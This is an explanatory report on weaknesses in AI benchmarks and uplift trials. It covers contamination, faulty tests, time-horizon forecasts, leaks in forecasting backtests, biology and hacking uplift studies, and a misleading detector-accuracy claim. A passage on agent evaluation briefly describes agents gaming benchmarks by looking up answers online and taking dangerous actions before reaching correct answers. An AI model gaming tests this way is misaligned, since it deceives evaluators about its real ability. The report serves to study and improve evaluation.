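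This seems a reasonable answer to the objection about risk, but the pilot would handle at most five papers per conference. Companies also make many of their safety claims in their own reports, which never go through peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of publishing at NeurIPS, but a company that found the rules too demanding could publish elsewhere.

Access to a study's materials also doesn't guarantee that its test is valid. A jailbreak study that released all its prompts and code would qualify for the public tier even if its judge scored useless answers as successful jailbreaks. Reviewers would still have to notice the problem, but they would have the material to find it.

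## Capability benchmarks and the forecasts built on them

Contamination, faulty marking and unrealistic tasks all distort the benchmark scores that forecasters use, though not always upwards. Even a large error in the scores can change a forecast of exponential growth surprisingly little. Anyone who took the best-known forecast of this kind at face value in early 2025 would have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

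### Writing new questions

Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions similar to a benchmark's, which can't have been in a model's training text, and seeing whether the model's score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, then the standard test of elementary maths, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned a new set of questions, GSM1k, to match GSM8k's style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by as much as 8% on the new questions, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size.

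They also calculated how likely each model was to generate the old questions. The more likely a model was to generate them, the more its score tended to drop on the new set. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, which is consistent with partial memorisation but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A model may have seen a test even if its score falls only slightly on new questions. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the test questions and always gets those right. If it can really solve 10% of such problems, it will score 28% on the test. If it can solve 70%, it will score 76%, and if it can solve 95%, it will score 96%. Memorising the same share of questions adds 18 points to the weakest model's score and one point to the strongest's. Contamination can therefore inflate scores most on very hard benchmarks, which are also the ones forecasters watch for early signs of a new ability.

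New questions work only if they are as hard as the old ones, and only until they leak too.

### A coding benchmark with errors in both directions

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of how well AI models program. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch fixes the bug and doesn't break anything else.

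OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct patch would fail if it used another name.

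The audit also found contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, looking for details that could only have come from training. All three had memorised some of the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, with its line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised.

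Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, and the faulty tests may matter more. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible without inside knowledge. A model that scores 80% has solved 400 problems. If 31 of those are among the flawed 82, it has solved 369 of the remaining 418, or 88%, so its published score would be too low despite the contamination.

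That calculation leaves out any help from memory on the sound problems. It also assumes that the 362 problems outside the audit are sound, though some may have tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI had some reason to want the benchmark dropped, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published transcripts of the memorised answers, so others can compare them with the original fixes.

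OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and a separate review by engineers judged 34.1% broken. If either figure is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66% to 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out.

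### Whether a project would accept the code

Even a patch that rightly passes its tests may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

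Maintainers can be strict with people too, so METR gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

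Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, while others broke other code or didn't fix the fault. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have done better. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

Forecasters need to know whether this gap is growing, but the study's estimates are too imprecise to settle that. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

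METR's results are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches, for 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the problems. If faulty tests were as common as OpenAI reports, one would expect more such cases. Perhaps the three projects METR studied have better tests than the others, or perhaps models that fail a faulty test have usually made a real mistake as well.

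### What benchmarks measure

SWE-bench Verified at least uses faults from real software, which is unusual. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Nearly half of the definitions they gave of what was being measured were contested, as with "harmlessness" in a test of a model's values.

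Questions chosen for convenience can also make a benchmark unrepresentative. Several benchmarks take questions from AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a lead of one or two points may be due to chance.

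Bean and colleagues didn't estimate how much these weaknesses change scores. Some of them lower scores, and may do so more for some models than for others. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, and complicated instructions lower weaker models' scores the most. When a newer model scores higher, part of the gain may come from following the format better. A forecaster who attributes the whole gain to better reasoning will overestimate the rate of progress.

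An average score also hides how evenly a model performs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on web research and similar work, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They measured consistency by taking the success rate p on each task and averaging

(2p − 1)²

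over all the tasks. Consider two agents that both succeed 80% of the time. If one always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance on every task, its consistency is 0.36. An office could give the first agent only the jobs it can do. The second would get a daily job right on all five days of a working week only 33% of the time.

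Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of model releases in the study, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and on GAIA it barely moved. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest this is one reason the economic effects of agents have been more gradual than people expected from benchmark scores. They say they could be wrong, because the choice of measures is partly subjective and because a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. However, they think each further reduction in errors will be harder than the last. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest ones now available.

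Rabanser and colleagues also found that benchmark errors had made agents look worse. Other researchers had identified mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose for every agent. The agents also looked less overconfident, because some of their correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

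The program around a model can also make its ability look lower than it is. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when its testers gave it a different set of tools and corrected some grading errors. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* then declared the benchmark solved.

Agents can score too high on a benchmark by looking up the answers online. A passing result doesn't show whether an agent did this or solved the task itself. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that testers read the log of what the agent did. The log may also reveal dangerous actions the agent took before reaching a correct answer.

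### How inflation moves a forecast

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in *Transformer*, reports that the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario called this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

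Suppose the true horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months. It will reach a target T after

d × log₂(T / H₀) months

If the measured horizon is k times the true one, the forecaster uses kH₀ instead of H₀ and expects to reach the target too early by

d × log₂ k months

The target doesn't appear in this second formula, so the error is the same whether the horizon is a week or a year.

| Measured horizon divided by true horizon (k) | Error if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Error if it doubles every 7 months |
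|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |

At the pace METR reported in November 2026, even a tenfold overstatement of what models can do makes the forecast only a year too early. If faulty tests or poor tools made the results understate what the models can do, the forecast is too late.

Benchmark errors are usually given in percentage points, so a forecaster has to convert them into errors in the time horizon. Suppose a model's success rate falls by about ten points each time the tasks double in length. If memorised answers raise its success rate by ten points at every length, its measured horizon will be twice the true one. On the same assumption, the 24-point gap between the maintainers' and the automatic tests' pass rates would change the horizon by a factor of about five, equivalent to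 eight to nine months of progress. This is only an illustration, because METR measured that gap on SWE-bench Verified rather than on the tasks it uses for time horizons.

Choosing a stricter standard has a similar effect. According to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the method, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. At about the same date, Bengio and colleagues reported a horizon of 30 minutes, roughly a tenth as long, for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. At the current pace, someone who needs 80% success but reads the 50% figure will therefore expect a given capability about a year too early, even if both measurements are perfect.

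When inflation grows over time, the measured growth rate is the sum of the true growth rate and the growth rate of the inflation. If the measured horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the inflation doubles every 24, then

1/d = 1/3.6 − 1/24

and the true doubling time, d, is about 4.2 months. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, the measured trend reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months. At the true rate it would take 26. If the inflation doubled every year, the true doubling time would be 5.1 months and the wait would be 32 months.

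Nobody has measured how fast inflation in time horizons is growing, or whether it is growing at all. The inflation would have to double about every seven and a half months to hide a true doubling time of seven months. A steady amount of contamination would not be nearly enough, because developers would have to be getting rapidly better at raising scores without improving the models' real abilities.

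### How the forecasts turned out

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour, and the usual estimate of the doubling time was seven months. Extending that trend would have given a little over two hours by late November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, but METR's figure was nearly five hours. The same trend would have given about seven hours by November 2026, when METR's figure was up to 27 hours.

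The 27-hour figure would fit the old trend only if METR had overstated it nearly fourfold while getting the 2025 starting point right. METR used new and harder tasks for the later measurement, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, and it says in the title of its November report that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". But even an error as large as twofold would leave the seven-month forecast too slow.

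Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics, rose even faster. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest section, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Anyone who concluded from the first score that AI would need years to solve such problems was proved wrong within 14 months.

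A score near zero is a poor guide to how long a task will stay difficult. A model may score that low because the problems require several steps and it is fairly likely to fail at each, and improvements at those steps multiply. With ten independent steps, a model that gets each one right 74% of the time solves 5% of the problems, and a model that gets each one right 99.8% of the time solves 98%.

People who inferred economic effects directly from benchmark scores seem to have overestimated how quickly those effects would appear. Rabanser and colleagues contrast the gradual effects of agents with predictions of rapid upheaval in the labour market. This mistake is compatible with underestimating progress in capabilities, because a model's ability can grow faster than expected while companies take longer than expected to use it.

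### A false claim followed by real proofs

Mathematics also shows how a forecaster can go wrong by reacting too strongly to hype. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers others had already published. Weil deleted the post.

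This error resembled leakage because the answers already existed and the model had access to them. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but that was not evidence for Weil's claim that it could prove new results.

When a company withdraws a claim that its AI proved a mathematical result, forecasters should return to the estimate they held before they heard the claim. They may trust the company less, but they have learned almost nothing about whether AI will remain unable to prove such results.

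A year later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Those three are 0.4% of the total, but nobody could have found every mistake in a day.

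The number of attempts matters here, as it does for jailbreaks. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is too low for a mathematician to expect the model to solve one particular problem, but hundreds of successes are more than enough to show a forecaster that AI can produce new mathematics at all.

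About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. People still have to confirm that the code states the intended theorem, but they don't have to trust the author's reasoning.

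In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The models couldn't have copied a solution from their training text, since nobody had found one. Contamination is therefore a much less plausible explanation for these proofs than for a higher benchmark score, and the proofs are strong independent evidence that the gains on tests such as FrontierMath reflected real ability.

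### Testing AI systems that make forecasts

Some researchers use language models to make the forecasts, and have claimed that the models match or beat people. The fairest test is to ask the models about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which a model is meant to answer questions about past events without access to the outcomes.

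Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which information about the future leaks into these tests. One is through the choice of questions. If a researcher keeps only questions that have already been settled, a question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can appear in a 2024 test only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred in this way.

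Giving away the answers to a small share of test questions can change a comparison between forecasters. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a model scores 0.20 on real questions and the other 10% of the test gives away the answers, its overall score can improve to 0.18 without any gain in forecasting skill.

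Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can be even easier. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they admit the judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

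Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the top results concerned American politics, an association that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages carry an old date but include later updates. Even when every page is old, a modern search engine may rank it highly because of what happened afterwards.

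What a model learned in training is harder to control. Developers state a cutoff date for the training text as guidance for users, not as a guarantee. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied having information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

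The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that removing dates from the material doesn't solve this problem, because a model may still recognise the events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines models that economists use to interpret central banks' statements. A model trained on text about the inflation of 2022 can appear to detect early signs of it in a statement from 2021. One check is to give the model only the date and ask what happened next. If it does well without the statement, it is relying on memory. But economic data contain few independent events, so even this check can't show whether a model remembers a particular quarter.

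A model can also copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction sites where people have posted probabilities and their reasons for years, and that text may be in the model's training data or search results. A model that repeats the crowd's estimate will match human accuracy without any forecasting skill.

Even a leak-free forecasting test can reward gambling. Suppose many questions depend on who wins an election that is a coin toss. A model that answers them all as if one candidate will win has a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one. A model that allows for both outcomes will usually score in between. If several developers gamble and one ranks first, its model may be no better than the one that allowed for both outcomes, and it would take a second election to find out.

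## Trials with people: do test scores predict real effects?

A benchmark measures what a model can do alone, but many worries about AI concern what people can do with its help. Researchers measure how much AI improves people's performance, which they call "uplift", by giving an AI system to some people but not others and comparing how well the two groups do a task. Several trials found much less uplift than benchmark scores had led people to expect, but most were small, and all tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

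### What randomization fixes and what it costs

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the AI. The two groups will be similar on average in skill and effort, so a difference in their results too large to be luck must come from the AI. The people without AI, called the control group, provide a baseline, and in most of the trials below they could use the internet.

Leakage matters less in a trial than in a benchmark, because a trial measures whether people complete the work, and a memorised answer affects that only if it helps them. But this depends on the tasks being realistic. In one early trial, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training, which may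 have given it an unfair advantage.

Trials also tend to be imprecise. Suppose each group has 76 people and about 6% of them complete a task. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 76), or 3.9 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a gap of seven points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people per group.

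Few research groups can afford a trial with 700 people. METR (2026) reports that Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 people cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 700 people would cost nearly $9 million. Creating a biology benchmark can cost even more than Active Site's trial did, as METR estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. But researchers can run a benchmark again on every new model, while a trial needs new participants each time.

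Trials are also slow. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. If METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, grew at its latest rate, it would roughly triple in those six months.

### Programmers who felt faster

In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks. The tasks took about two hours each and came from open-source projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. After a programmer described a task, a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

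The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, even though the times they themselves reported for each task showed a slowdown.

Programmers in other trials had benefited even from older AI tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials covering 4,867 developers and found that AI suggestions increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. That estimate has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. METR's participants worked on large projects with strict standards and knew the code very well, which probably left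 less for AI to add. More than half had never used Cursor before the trial.

The slowdown probably didn't last. METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new programmers were 4% faster, with a confidence interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the real benefit was larger because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

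Some of these programmers wouldn't join the trial, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 20% of the total time, but if the programmer holds back those four tasks, the trial will find no saving. Randomization can't correct this, because the programmer holds the tasks back before it happens.

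The earlier trial may have had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to complete without AI.

METR is therefore considering other designs. It could assign fixed tasks, which programmers couldn't hold back, but these would be less like their real work. It could have each programmer use AI for everything or nothing, but enthusiasts would be even less willing to join. METR (2026) has also run a survey. It considers surveys useful but flawed, because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. The programmers in its first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 39 percentage points.

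### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, gave up randomization so that they could study many more people. They used data on over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code suggestions, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

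| Measure | Level with AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that the two mostly need each other. For one stage of production, with equal weights chosen for illustration, this gives

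output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1 and AI raises code to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

New apps also became more common in three of the four app marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps didn't increase. Developers may have started using AI just as they began a busy project, which would exaggerate AI's effect. But their activity wasn't rising faster than the comparison group's before they adopted the tools.

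*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a 46% rise to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18% for adopting AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

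The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. With people checking a smaller share of the work, a steady reversal rate is weaker evidence that the code was good. The study also didn't measure releases or the value of the extra code.

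Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero. This difference may help explain METR's first result, because that trial used mature projects, where AI seems to help least. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research should therefore account for the kind of code researchers work on, and not rely on how much more of it they write.

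### Trials of biological misuse

Language models' high scores on biology tests have raised fears that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. The first studies of this risk couldn't measure well how much help the models added. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that could be misused. The exercise had no control group, so nobody knows how much the participants would have found with a search engine.

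In 2024, the research organisation RAND published an exercise in which 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the exercise could have missed a substantial effect, and the language models it tested dated from summer 2023.

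In Active Site's trial of practical work, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that represented skills relevant to producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

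Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it (the risk ratio) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against AI tripling the completion rate, but it can't rule out a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

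Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which makes a true rate above about 13% implausible, so the forecast for that group was too high. The forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, but the trial can't exclude that.

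More detailed measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On a cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

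AI helped novices far more with biology tasks on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires skills that text can't easily teach. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But bad advice from the models also seems to have played a part, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues.

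On one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have got the planning right, but only 12 succeeded. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate in the practical part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). People with workable plans may also have been better at laboratory work, so better advice might not have helped everyone else as much as the 41% figure suggests. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to how much current models would help.

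### Newer models and stricter thresholds

Trials of newer models have mostly tested written plans, not laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and a consultancy, had 527 people with limited training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without help from an unreleased AI model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The model gave "material uplift" only in the radiological domain. Amazon then added safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

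The model may have had some effect in biology despite the finding of no material uplift. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and equal at least 10% of the scoring range. It had to meet both conditions when people wrote a plan from scratch and again when they revised an existing one. This strict rule reduces false alarms, but a real benefit could easily fail one of the tests, especially with only about 45 people in each biology group.

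Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran an even smaller study to test whether Beam helped a novice with a biological plan more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, though it acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two AI models doesn't show how either compares with no AI, and a small sample can't rule out much. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

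Some researchers doubt that such trials should aim for a statistical verdict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, recommends recording in detail how AI changes people's work, and argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed records are useful, as the later analysis of Active Site's notebooks shows. But a developer that has promised to hold back a model above some level of risk needs to make a yes-or-no decision, which requires an estimate of how large the uplift could be.

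### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

RAND has also run a hacking trial for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them with AI. The trial ended before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so evidence about that model has to come from benchmarks and real use.

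Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on two skills, finding flaws in software and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw). It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

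In this case, weak tests hid a real advance. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, often because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while no other model completed it.

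The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help organisations secure their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget and code.

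The developers of curl, the data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may have had few flaws left to find after so much checking, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary software. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, which save people time.

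### Where trials and benchmarks agree

Trials and benchmarks tend to agree when the real task closely resembles the test. AI greatly improved novices' accuracy on biology questions, and developers who used it wrote much more code. Trial results differ from benchmark results when success also depends on work that AI doesn't do, such as handling cells, reviewing code or persuading people to use an app.

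Exploit benchmarks should be a better guide to real attacks than biology benchmarks are to laboratory work, because an exploit is a program that a tester can run to see whether it works. But real attackers also have to avoid detection and get past active defenders, so even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't show how many attacks would succeed.

Trials that find no benefit also become outdated as models improve. A trial's confidence interval gives an upper limit on how much the tested models could have helped, but that limit doesn't apply to later models. Before paying for another trial, researchers can check whether newer models still give bad advice at the steps where earlier participants failed. If the newer models no longer do, the old result is no longer reassuring.

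## How published figures reach policymakers

Few people who make decisions about AI read the trials and benchmark papers themselves. They see a figure in a briefing, a speech, an advertisement or a news story, often without the conditions under which it holds. This can inflate an accurate result, or keep a bad one in use after researchers have rejected it.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, with unlimited use for $49 a month. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and claimed that the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia.

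The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) describes where the figure came from. Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and called it an academic detector.

The students tested the model on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and published all the results. The model scored 98.3% on academic text. On other text, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written items. The error arose when Workado reused one of the students' figures without the others. Workado never tested the model on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted.

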